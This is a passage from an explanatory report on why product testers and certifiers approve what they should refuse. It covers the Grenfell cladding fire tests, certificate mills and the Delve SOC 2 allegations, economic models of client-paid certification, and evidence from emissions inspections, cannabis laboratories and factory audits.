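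Even the class B result was doubtful. In 2016 Claude Wehrle, an Arconic manager who handled certification, emailed colleagues that the company had got it by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what he meant, but it noted that the specimen had a 50-millimetre air gap, while later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres.

To sell to British housing projects, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier of building products. Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to hand over any test data it had. When the BBA asked in 2007 for fire data on the standard panel, Wehrle sent the riveted result, called it "the fire reaction certificate", and did not mention the cassette test. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered both the riveted and cassette forms. The cassette form was later used on Grenfell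 Tower.

Wehrle said that the cassette result came from a single specimen, that colleagues thought it was a fluke, and that Arconic relied on the BBA to ask for whatever it needed. Moore-Bick and colleagues rejected this and concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the failure. If the company had really believed the result was a fluke, it had every reason to repeat the test, but it did not. In later tests, no version of the panel with a polyethylene core reached class B. Wehrle refused to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts disclosure to foreign proceedings. Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, did appear. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that he accepted the company had told the BBA a "misleading half truth".

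The BBA had agreed to certify the panel as it left the factory, although nobody would install it in that state. The French classification document stated that class B applied only to the riveted form, but the BBA issued a certificate for both forms. Its project manager told the Inquiry that he considered the fixing method irrelevant because the BBA was assessing only the product, an approach the Inquiry called fundamentally unsound.

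#### Kingspan used an old result for a new foam

For walls more than 18 metres high, English guidance allowed combustible insulation only if the complete wall system had passed a full-scale fire test. In that test, called BS 8414, a laboratory builds a wall several metres high, lights a fire at its base and measures how far the flames and heat travel. A pass applies only to that exact combination of panels, insulation and barriers.

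Kingspan passed a fire test in May 2005 with one system that contained its K15 foam, and then marketed the foam as suitable for tall buildings in general. In 2006 it changed the foam's chemistry and perforated its foil covering, although the foil supplier had warned that the holes could let burning gases out. Kingspan still used the 2005 test to sell the new version.

The new foam did much worse. In the first full-scale test that included it, in December 2007, the fire was so fierce that the laboratory stopped the test early for fear that the building would catch fire. A Kingspan employee, Ivor Meredith, described a "raging inferno" in a report to his managers. Three more tests failed in 2008. No system with the new foam passed until 2015, and Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 report until October 2020, when the Inquiry was investigating it.

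Kingspan also claimed a British rating called Class 0, which concerns how a product's surface contributes to a fire. It got the rating by testing the foil stuck to a non-combustible board, without the foam. The test standard required testing the whole product, and an outside adviser had told Kingspan to do so before making any claim, but the company argued that the wording of the official guidance allowed it to test the surface alone. The Inquiry found that Kingspan's continued use of the old fire test was deliberate, though the company's former technical director called it a mistake.

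#### Celotex hid part of the wall

Celotex wanted a share of Kingspan's market. In November 2013 Jonathan Roper, who ran the project, warned colleagues that the insulation realistically should not go behind most cladding panels, because "in the event of a fire it will burn". The company went ahead, but for the test it chose a panel with a better fire rating than the aluminium and polyethylene panels then in common use. Roper's team had put the chance of passing with the common panels at under 50%, even with improved fire barriers.

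The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran the test in February 2014 and stopped it after 26 minutes, when flames rose above the top of the wall. For the second test, which the wall passed in May, Celotex used thicker cladding panels. It also added boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, near the temperature sensors whose readings determined the result, and hid the boards behind thinner panels. Board and panel together were 14 millimetres thick, compared with 12 for the surrounding panels.

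Celotex left the boards out of its drawings and its marketing. Paul Evans, one of the managers in charge, told the Inquiry that he had not known about the boards until he found a reference to them on his phone in 2017. The Inquiry did not believe him, and he eventually accepted that he must have known by mid-May 2014, within two weeks of the test.

Philip Clark, the BRE employee who supervised both tests, denied knowing about the boards. Two Celotex employees remembered discussing them with him, and the Inquiry accepted their account. Clark also denied commenting on the first test, which failed, until his own head camera recording showed him telling Celotex's staff he had "seen worse". The Inquiry concluded that BRE was complicit in what Celotex did.

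After Kingspan's failed test in 2007, BRE staff remarked privately, according to Meredith's report at the time, that the foam had gone on burning after the flame was out and that they did not remember it doing so in 2005. Officially, BRE would say only that the system as a whole had failed. The BRE witnesses denied making any such distinction, but the Inquiry preferred Meredith's account. The official line was correct under the test's rules, but it left the most useful observation out of the formal result.

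### What an honest tester could have noticed

A technician watching a Volkswagen on the rollers would have seen nothing wrong, because the instruments were accurate and the car really was clean during the test. But a modest change to the laboratory test could expose the problem. When California's engineers ran one phase of the standard cycle several times in a row on an updated car, the NOx rose as the run went on.

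Daihatsu's examiners could have found more by inspecting the test cars. Anyone who removes a door trim and compares it with a production part can see notches in it, and a timer needs wiring that a normal car lacks. But a production car may not exist yet when the maker seeks approval. The data that Daihatsu swapped in 1998 would have been harder to swap if the examiner had copied it straight from the measuring system. But only a crash test, not an inspection of parts or records, could have settled whether the three trucks would leak fuel.

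Although the BBA could not see the test that Arconic had withheld, it could tell that a cassette test was missing, because the certificate was to cover cassettes and every fire result in the file was for something else. It could have asked for one without suspecting fraud. Kingspan's substitution was harder to spot from documents, because Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry but kept its name. To catch it, a certifier would have had to ask whether the product had changed since 2005, or buy a current board and fire-test it.

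If the Inquiry is right about what Clark knew, the tester at Celotex's second test only needed to report the boards, not detect them. It's less clear how much difference the boards made. The first wall failed without them, but it also had thinner panels, and one Celotex employee recalled Clark saying that the second wall would have passed without them. Celotex could have found out by testing the same wall again without the boards, but it did not do this before it started selling the insulation for tall buildings.

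## Certifiers that sell certificates without a real audit

Before a certifier issues a management-system certificate, its auditors normally read the organisation's documents, visit its premises, interview staff and check whether the records match the written procedures. They return about once a year. This process applies to certificates for quality control, information security and, more recently, AI management (ISO/IEC 42001). A certificate issued without an audit looks the same as one issued after an audit. The client knows that nobody came, but has little reason to object because it wanted the certificate.

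### From forgery to the skipped audit

Some false certificates are forged rather than issued by a certificate mill. A forger takes a real certifier's certificate and puts another company's name on it. As with an altered test report, a buyer can quickly detect the forgery by asking the supposed issuer or checking a certificate database.

Other certificates do come from the body named on them, but that body had no authority to issue them. For voluntary standards such as ISO 9001, the main standard for quality management, many countries let anyone open a certification business without accreditation. An unaccredited certifier may still do careful work, but a mill has good reason to avoid accreditors. Some mills invent an accreditor so that the certificate carries two official-looking logos. Asking such a certifier to verify a certificate is useless, because it will confirm that the certificate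 is genuine. The buyer also has to check the accreditor, for instance by finding out whether it has signed the Global ACI arrangement.

A legitimate certifier can also issue certificates outside its approved field. Henan Qijian, a Chinese certifier, issued 23 certificates to 15 companies for services such as transport and education, which its state approval did not cover. Twenty-one of the certificates were later revoked. China's market regulator made the case public in September 2026, along with five others (李, 2026, *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例*).

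A certifier that has every approval it needs but skips the audits is the hardest to catch, because its certificates pass any check a buyer can make from a desk. Detecting the fraud requires reading the audit file and, since that may also be forged, asking the client's staff whether an auditor ever came.

### Why empty certificates sell

A company usually seeks a certificate because a customer or a tender requires one. If the customer only wants to see the document, a thorough audit gives the company no sales advantage. It also costs more, takes up staff time and may turn up problems. The company will therefore prefer the fastest and cheapest certifier whose certificates its customers accept.

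The market for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how a company protects its customers' data, has moved far in this direction. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, a podcast about the American start-up Delve, McKenzie argues that such regimes were designed to spread from firm to firm and brought many more firms into their scope. A large company asks its software suppliers for a report, and they may have to ask their own suppliers for one. Many of these suppliers are small and want the report only to close a sale.

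Dozens of software vendors now serve companies that need a SOC 2 report. Some promise results in weeks or even hours, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, before the allegations against Delve became widely known. Most vendors are not accounting firms and can't issue the report, so some refer clients to networks of accountants they have built, often small firms. An accountant in such a network depends on the vendor for work, and the vendor has already told the client how quickly the audit will be finished. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees.

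A fast audit can still be a real one. Software that pulls access records straight from a client's systems removes the need to collect screenshots, and the records may be better evidence. Linton also says that companies that care about security value a proper examination, even though they would rather have no findings. But they have to pay for the hours it takes, and their customers often can't tell a proper audit from an empty one.

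Customers' habits make this worse. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes procurement teams that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has an interest in making this claim. It is still plausible, because an employee can satisfy the purchasing procedure by filing the report, and reading it closely may only delay a deal that colleagues want.

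### Masks in 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments urgently needed protective masks and bought them from sellers they had never dealt with. The International Accreditation Forum, then the world association for certification accreditation, held an emergency meeting about an apparent outbreak of fake ISO 13485 certificates. Ramaley (2020) reports in *Possible Cure for Outbreak of Fake Certificates From Covid-19 Pandemic* that companies selling N95 masks were the most common users of the fake certificates.

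ISO 13485 is a management-system standard for makers of medical devices, so even a genuine certificate would not have been evidence that the masks filtered anything. A hurried buyer could wrongly believe both that the certificate was real and that it certified the mask.

Europe also had a problem with documents from bodies that had no authority over masks. EU law puts filtering masks such as the FFP2 in its highest risk class for protective equipment, so a notified body must examine the model, and the same or another notified body must monitor production. The four-digit number of the body that monitors production appears next to the CE mark. A member state must have designated these bodies for protective equipment, so one designated only for machinery, for example, cannot approve a mask.

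Sellers nevertheless offered masks with "certificates" from bodies that lacked this designation, and the European Safety Federation, a trade association for suppliers of protective equipment, warned buyers about them. Such a document could show the CE mark, the name of a real European company and the title of the correct mask standard. Some recorded only a voluntary review of the seller's own paperwork, so they might have contained nothing false even though they were not valid EU approvals. Because the issuer could truthfully confirm that such a document was genuine, buyers needed to check the EU's public list of notified bodies to see whether the issuer was designated for protective equipment.

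### China's six cases

Beijing Haihang Shidai Certification Center had the state approval that certifiers in China need to operate. According to 李, it failed to make required site visits, forged audit files and issued false conclusions. It also shortened audits, worked outside its approved scope, and neither suspended nor withdrew certificates when clients stopped meeting the requirements. The Beijing authorities confiscated 4.18 million yuan (nearly $600,000) of illegal income, fined the company 311,000 yuan, revoked its approval and put it on a public blacklist.

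The fine was about 7% of the illegal income. Suppose a mill keeps its income *G* if nobody catches it, and otherwise loses all of it and pays a fine of 0.074*G*. If *q* is the chance of being caught, its expected gain is

(1 − *q*)*G* − 0.074*qG*,

which stays positive until *q* reaches about 93%. The calculation leaves out the mill's costs and the loss of future business. That loss is probably the real deterrent, at least for an owner who can't simply start again under another name.

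The state had designated Shanghai Tianwei Certification Technology to certify power banks under the China Compulsory Certification (CCC) scheme, which combines tests of a sample with inspections of the factory. When the company inspected factories that no longer met the quality requirements, it let them keep their certificates. When it found serious "consistency" problems, meaning that the products did not match the certified design, it did not promptly suspend the certificates. It also closed cases in which the factory's repairs were inadequate, and it let more than a year pass between the first and second inspections.

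A consistency check is one of the few steps in certification that can expose a golden sample after approval. The certifier Shanghai Tianwei found faults through its check but did not act on them. It was not quite a certificate mill, because it did inspect factories, but buyers of the power banks were little better off than if it hadn't. The Shanghai authorities confiscated 77,600 yuan from the company, fined it 200,000 yuan and revoked its designation for power banks and lithium-ion batteries.

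The smaller cases show how certifiers weaken an ordinary audit. Tianzhun Certification did the first stage of an audit remotely because the client had come from another certifier and had a "mature" system. It then cut the number of audit days because its team was experienced and worked fast. The rules allow neither reason, though both sound sensible. Another certifier, Oulisi, audited a company in Jiangxi that could not produce an outside test report for its products, and accepted a letter promising to fix this. It recorded the company's missing environmental assessment as a "suggestion for improvement". Oulisi's illegal income in the case was 2,100 yuan, about $300. If that was the whole fee, it probably couldn't have paid for much auditing.

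The Shenzhen certifier Pinzhixin, which also lost its approval, tried hardest to hide what it had done. Its lead auditor left partway through an audit without visiting key sites, and the company forged meeting records and sent false data to the regulator's online platform. Once the investigation began, it changed its legal representative, altered the platform's historical data to invent a supplementary audit, forged a resignation and posted videos giving its own version of events.

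Random official checks, in which the regulator draws both the companies and the inspectors by lot, exposed the Beijing and Shanghai certifiers and Pinzhixin. A random check of certificates led to Tianzhun, and local inspectors found the other two. As far as 李's account shows, none of the six cases began with a complaint from a customer who had relied on a certificate, which is what one would expect if customers rarely check the audit behind it. The cases can't show how common such conduct is, because the regulator picked them as typical examples and did not publish how many certifiers it had checked to find them.

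### Delve and SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. The company describes its systems and lists its controls, such as who may log in to a database. An independent accounting firm then designs and runs tests and records the result for each control. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Many buyers treat a SOC 2 report as a certificate, though strictly speaking it is not one.

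Delve sells software that prepares companies for these reports and for certificates such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and investors later valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed a few hundred clients, alleging that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the fraud claims were false but confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports".

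People at several client companies then pooled what they knew and, in March 2026, published their allegations in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They had analysed the text of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and alleged that nearly all came from one template. Most accounts repeat the figure of 493 nearly identical reports out of 494, which comes from searches for particular sentences. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. These matches show a shared template, which Delve does not really dispute, but they don't show that the auditors tested nothing.

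The auditors' conclusions are more troubling. DeepDelver alleges that the tests and results were the same in all 259 Type II reports. Each report stated that one control "could not be tested because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Each also stated that no customer had left during the period and that no significant changes had taken place in key roles. Suppose that every company had a 90% chance of losing no customers in three months, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 lost none would be

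0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²,

or roughly one in 700 billion. Even at 99% per company it would be only about 7%. If the drafts are genuine, at least some of these statements were almost certainly wrong when someone put them there.

They were drafts, though, and the dispute is about what happened next. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. It adds that it uses the auditors' own templates and that overlap is normal when many clients adopt the same controls. An auditor could start from a template and replace its placeholder results after testing.

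DeepDelver disputes this defence, alleging that some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions while the client's description of its own system was still blank. This would matter little if the auditor later replaced those conclusions, but DeepDelver also alleges that the final reports had the same text as the drafts. For the payments company Ziina, the only alleged difference was the auditor's digital signature. If that holds across the leaked reports, either the auditors' test results exactly matched the template's prewritten text hundreds of times, or nobody did the tests properly. The auditors' working papers would settle this, since they should record which systems the auditors examined and when.

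DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied fake evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment that listed the same ten risks for every customer. Delve calls these templates and holds customers responsible for reviewing and correcting them. Customers do share responsibility, because a client that signs minutes for a meeting it never held has made a false record, even if someone else wrote the text. DeepDelver says that its own company, a Delve customer, adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. When Delve's software later gave a potential customer false answers based on those policies, they "kept [their] mouths shut".

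The account, if true, fits the economics of a certificate mill. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales process and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour security test. Many of its client's customers never looked at the report. Others sent detailed questions that the client could not answer honestly, and it lost several deals. An empty report can be worse than none when buyers read it, because the supplier discovers its gaps in the middle of a sale.

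DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went to one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both operate from India behind nominal American addresses. An auditor's location doesn't indicate the quality of its work, but it would matter if Delve had told clients the firms were based elsewhere. Delve says the firms in its network are independent, accredited and widely used, and that clients may choose their own. Neither The Tech nor IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) includes a reply from the two audit firms.

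Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. On 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack, and said the person behind them was not a whistleblower, as The Tech reports. Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve repeated its denial and offered customers a free new audit, a free security test and clearer labels on its templates. In late May, Chio still described the allegations as unproven.

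The accounting profession has acted on the general problem without ruling on Delve. Accounting firms in the AICPA's peer review programme have another firm examine their work every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). Under the new advice, if a firm's timetables look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare several engagements, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or test procedures suggest that the firm did not fit its work to the client. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review finished work.

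To detect a copied audit report, as with copied test data, someone has to compare it with another report. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, had told the Journal of Accountancy months earlier that any five reports from some providers were the same apart from the logo. A customer with a single supplier's report has nothing to compare it with, but a large company with hundreds of suppliers probably has enough reports on file to make the comparison itself.

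## Why testers approve what they should refuse

A laboratory that fails a product has to give bad news to the client who is paying it. The client may repair the product and come back, or try another laboratory. The people the failure protects usually never hear about it, and they pay the laboratory nothing. This is the weakness of the client-pays model, in which the assessed firm chooses and pays its own tester. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the model is common well beyond product testing, for instance in audits of company accounts and pollution checks.

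### What a false report is worth

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to falsify one report. An honest test would cost it *c*. If it reports a failure, the client leaves with probability *r* and takes future profits of *V* with it. Someone detects a false report with probability *q*, and detection costs the laboratory *L* in fines and lost business. Falsifying pays if

*c* + *rV* > *qL*.

In an invented example, a test costs $2,000. The client is worth $10,000 in future profits and has a one in five chance of leaving, so *rV* is also $2,000. The laboratory therefore gains $4,000 from a false report, but loses $200,000 if it is detected. Honesty is the better choice only if *q* is above 2%, meaning that more than one false report in 50 is detected.

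A laboratory often makes only one of the two gains. If it copies old data for a good product, it saves *c*, but it was not at risk of losing the client, because the product would have passed. If it runs the test and changes the result, it has already spent *c* and gains only *rV*. In the example, a detection rate above 1% would deter either laboratory. A laboratory makes both gains when it skips the test on a product it expects to fail. Any bribe from the client adds to the gain.

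Price competition can turn *c* from a bonus into something testers need to stay in business. Once some testers skip the work, they can charge less than the work costs, and honest rivals must match them or lose the job. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a yearly pollution audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most plants, that was well below the researchers' estimate of the cost of three visits and the laboratory analysis, so an auditor who accepted such a fee would lose money by taking all the measurements.

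Now suppose the laboratory falsifies 100 reports. It gains $400,000, which is twice *L*. If the penalty is fixed, the laboratory comes out $200,000 ahead even when detection is certain. In this example, a fixed penalty cannot deter a laboratory that expects to falsify more than 50 reports.

The threat of closure deters a laboratory less when regulators detect false reports late. Suppose a regulator checked every report on arrival, had a 2% chance of noticing each false one, and shut the laboratory at the first discovery. The laboratory would file 50 false reports on average before it closed, and would just break even. But regulators tend to check late. The FCC had recognised SLG-CPC for more than four years before an engineer asked about its duplicate data, and STS for almost nine years before it opened that case. The penalty has to grow with the number of false reports to deter a laboratory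 that can expect years without a check.

Losing future business can add to the penalty. If the laboratory's future profits are worth $1 million to its owner and detection would end them, *L* rises to $1.2 million, and a detection rate of about 0.33% is enough to deter a single false report. An owner about to retire has much less to lose.

### Economists' models of paid certifiers

A certifier can be useless to buyers without lying. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), in which a certifier chooses its fee and how much it reveals. Suppose the values of products are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the makers and the certifier can tell what each is worth. The certifier offers a certificate to any product for $49. Buyers pay $50, the average value, for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless. Every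 maker therefore buys a certificate, including the maker of the worthless product. The certificate carries no information, and the certifier collects almost everything that buyers pay. In Lizzeri's model, competition can solve this, because a rival can attract the makers of good products by revealing more.

But Lizzeri assumes that certifiers keep their promises about what they will reveal. Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) drops that assumption. In his model, a certifier can take a bribe to approve a bad product, but it loses its future fees if buyers find out. It stays honest only if those fees are worth more than the bribe, so fees must be high, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. If competition pushes fees down to cost, the certifier has no future profit to lose by taking a bribe. A certifier with many clients has more to lose,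 so honest certification tends towards a single large firm.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) explained how published ratings can be too high when every rater is honest. A company that issues a bond collects several ratings and publishes the best. Suppose each rating equals the truth plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the better of two ratings is then

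σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

above the truth, and the best of three is about 0.85σ above it. For a simple bond the raters nearly agree, so σ is small and shopping around gains little. For a complicated one they disagree more, and investors who don't know about the discarded ratings will pay too much. The same arithmetic applies to a manufacturer that commissions three fire tests and files one.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models this kind of shopping when raters are willing to inflate. In the model, issuers pay only for ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. A second agency can make matters worse, because an issuer that gets a poor rating from one can go to the other. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and a default is less likely to expose an inflated rating.

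Two studies of real ratings fit these models. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, according to *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Also in 2011, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Duflo and colleagues report that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

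Reputation can keep a tester honest only if the people who rely on its reports discover that one was false, know who issued it, and can take away business worth more than the tester gains by cheating. Radio certificates meet almost none of these conditions. A householder whose Wi-Fi suffers interference from a neighbour's speaker doesn't know which laboratory tested the speaker and has no business to take away from it. The tester also has a reputation among its clients, who may value it for being lenient.

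### What vehicle inspections reveal

Emissions inspections are a good place to look for this effect because governments keep records of millions of them and can track the same car across tests. In many places, private garages do most of the testing. Drivers want a pass and gain little from an accurate result.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) summarises earlier work which found that inspectors at private firms in California failed about 20% of cars, while state officials failed about 40%. The officials carried out roughly 2,500 roadside inspections a year on randomly chosen cars, and the comparison allows for differences between the vehicles. The private inspectors' leniency is surprising because garages can earn money by repairing the cars they fail. The gap disappeared for late-model cars at new-car dealers, where a warranty covered the repairs and the owner had less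 reason to mind a failure.

Fraud may not explain the whole gap. Drivers can have a car tuned before a planned inspection but not before a roadside check, and an inspector may warm up the engine, which lowers emissions.

Hubbard then used 1992 data to measure how much a garage loses by failing a car, which is *rV* in the model. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage an average of $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit. Regulators did not publish garages' failure rates, but demand was still lower at garages that failed more cars, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Drivers probably learned about garages from their own results and from each other.

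Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price, so stations could not compete on it. For each station, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since 7% of cars failed, that means roughly one failure in a hundred became a pass. The effect is small, but it appears where competition for customers would produce it:

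- Stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when they had rivals nearby.
- The effect was concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose test rules make it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes.
- Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.
- Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

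Busy and quiet streets may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, but it is hard to think of a difference that would produce all four patterns.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each town. In 13 markets, it allowed one more. The researchers followed cars at least ten years old at the stations that were already open. After the new competitor opened, the chance that the same car passed the whole inspection rose by almost 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars on emissions. The rise began about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing stations wanted to be known for easy passes by then.

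The effect was strongest where a company had previously been the only one in town, and later entrants added little to it. This may explain the small effects found in New York, where most drivers already had plenty of choice. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile, they also found almost no effect.

Their model shows why two stations may both cheat although both would earn more if neither did. Suppose 100 drivers pay $20 each, and ignore the cost of running the inspections. If the stations behave alike, they get 50 drivers each. If only one is lenient, it gets 80, and the other 20 accept an honest test to avoid the queue. Cheating also carries an expected penalty for every car the lenient station handles. (The figures are invented, but they fit the model's equations.)

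| Expected penalty per car | Both honest | One lenient, one honest | Both lenient | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1,000 each | $1,120 and $400 | $700 each | Both lenient |
| $9 | $1,000 each | $880 and $400 | $550 each | Both honest or both lenient |
| $13 | $1,000 each | $560 and $400 | $350 each | Both honest |

At $9, each station would stay honest if it were sure the other would too. If it thinks the other is equally likely to cheat or stay honest, it cheats, because cheating earns it an average of $715 and honesty earns it $700. A single owner of both stations would stay honest, because drivers would have nowhere else to go and cheating would bring only the penalty.

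The Chilean estimates become smaller and less precise if the calculation leaves out each station's own long-term trend. The researchers also found about 20% more fine-particle pollution in towns that gained a competitor, which suggests that dirty cars were escaping repair. But the government had added stations mainly because the number of cars in those towns was growing, which could also have raised pollution.

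Chile already uses an obvious remedy, close supervision of the stations. Officials visit each one about once a week, unannounced, and sometimes follow a car through the whole inspection. Even so, in ten years the ministry terminated only three concessions for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicles. Officials can easily check that a machine is calibrated, but they will rarely see anyone manipulate a test. And when every station passes about the same share of cars, none stands out in the data.

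In Mexico City, clients rewarded testers with cash. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012) covers emissions tests on 1.6 million vehicles at the city's 80 centres in 2003. Technicians could not type in the emissions reading, which the computer took directly from the exhaust, but they could type in the car's details. For a bribe, a technician would test a clean "donor" car a second time and record the result under the dirty car's registration.

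Two readings of the same car tend to be more alike than readings of two different cars. Oliva therefore looked for tests whose results were suspiciously close to the previous test's, after allowing for the cars' characteristics. By this measure, 63 of the 80 centres used donor cars. Oliva then modelled owners' decisions to retest, pay a bribe or put off the test, and estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars had paid a bribe. The average bribe was estimated at about $20, compared with $16 for an official test.

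Oliva's figures depend on assumptions about what honest pass rates would have been, but undercover reporters had found much the same thing in 2002. They took a car that exceeded the limits to seven randomly chosen centres, and six passed it for a "tip" of $5 to $40. At the time, the centres had surveillance cameras and were subject to unannounced inspections.

### Cannabis laboratories

American states that allow cannabis sales require laboratories to measure how much THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, the cannabis contains. Growers choose the laboratory, and products with more THC sell for more. Growers' interest is therefore much like a driver's, except that they want a high THC reading instead of a pass.

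Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, compared the state's six largest cannabis-testing laboratories. After learning that their data contained duplicate records, they published new figures, based on 215,285 results, in an *Author Correction* (2020). For ordinary high-THC flower, the laboratory with the lowest readings reported a median of 17.6% THC and the one with the highest reported 23.1%. Large differences between laboratories remained after the researchers allowed for the grower, the strain and the date.

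Jikomes and Zoorob attributed the gap to testing methods and did not accuse anyone of fraud. Honest differences in method can still do harm in this market by raising the average reading. If one laboratory's equipment happens to read high, growers will move to it, and its owner has no commercial reason to look for the error.

Stronger evidence of manipulation comes from test results for cannabis flower near 20% THC, the minimum many shops prefer. That figure has no biological meaning, so honest results should be about as common just below it as just above it. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) found that the frequency of results jumped at the threshold by about 43% in Nevada and 17% in Washington. The jump was 47% at two Washington laboratories that had their licences suspended for testing irregularities, compared with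 1%, indistinguishable from zero, at the state's busiest laboratory.

To check whether growers had caused the jump by picking their best buds for the sample, Zoorob repeated the comparison using only growers who had sent products to both the busiest laboratory and the suspended ones. The jump was 52% at the suspended laboratories and 2% at the busiest. The cause is less clear in Colorado. The Conversation reports that a researcher there found an average of about 15% THC in flower that sellers had labelled at 20% to 24%, but could not say whether growers' choice of samples or laboratory fraud was to blame.

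### The case for competition and a good name

Many people in the testing business would object that credibility is all a tester has to sell. A large, well-known firm that wrongly approves one client's product risks losing business in dozens of countries, so by this argument it should be stricter than a small local laboratory.

Some of the evidence supports this. In California, chain stores such as Sears failed more cars than independent garages did. In Washington, the cannabis laboratory with the lowest THC readings also tested the most flower samples, a third of the total across six laboratories, so its strictness had not driven all its customers away.

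Hubbard explains the chain stores differently. An employee of a big organisation gains little personally when a driver comes back, and so has less reason to help a car pass. If that is right, companies can get some of the benefit by separating the staff who test from the staff who win business, whatever the company's reputation. BRE, a former government laboratory, had a respected name, but the Grenfell Inquiry still judged it complicit in Celotex's misleading fire test.

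The large strict laboratory in Washington also shows only that an honest laboratory can survive for a while. According to an analysis described in Cannabis Science and Technology (2025), laboratories there with above-average THC results gained market share month after month, though some of them eventually had to close. Erickson reports in the chemistry magazine *C&EN* that cannabis laboratories trying to do the right thing say they are losing customers, and that many are laying off staff or have shut. Those laboratories have an interest in blaming their rivals, but their complaint is consistent with the market-share figures.

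Competition among testers mostly gives whoever chooses the tester more of what they want. Drivers want to pass, and growers want high numbers. A retailer that hires an inspector to check a shipment before paying for it wants to know what is wrong, so a second inspection firm should make the work better or cheaper. Brand value likewise protects the public when the tester's best customers would leave over a false report, but it does little if an accurate report would drive them away.

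### Auditors who don't know they are lenient

In the model at the start of this section, the tester knows that a report is false. Audits of working conditions illustrate other causes of wrongful approvals well, because they leave so much to judgement. Brands that buy from foreign factories use these audits to check for dangers such as blocked fire exits. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan only weeks after auditors had certified it to a standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

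Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed almost 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when:

- someone on the team had audited that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
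- everyone on the team was a man.

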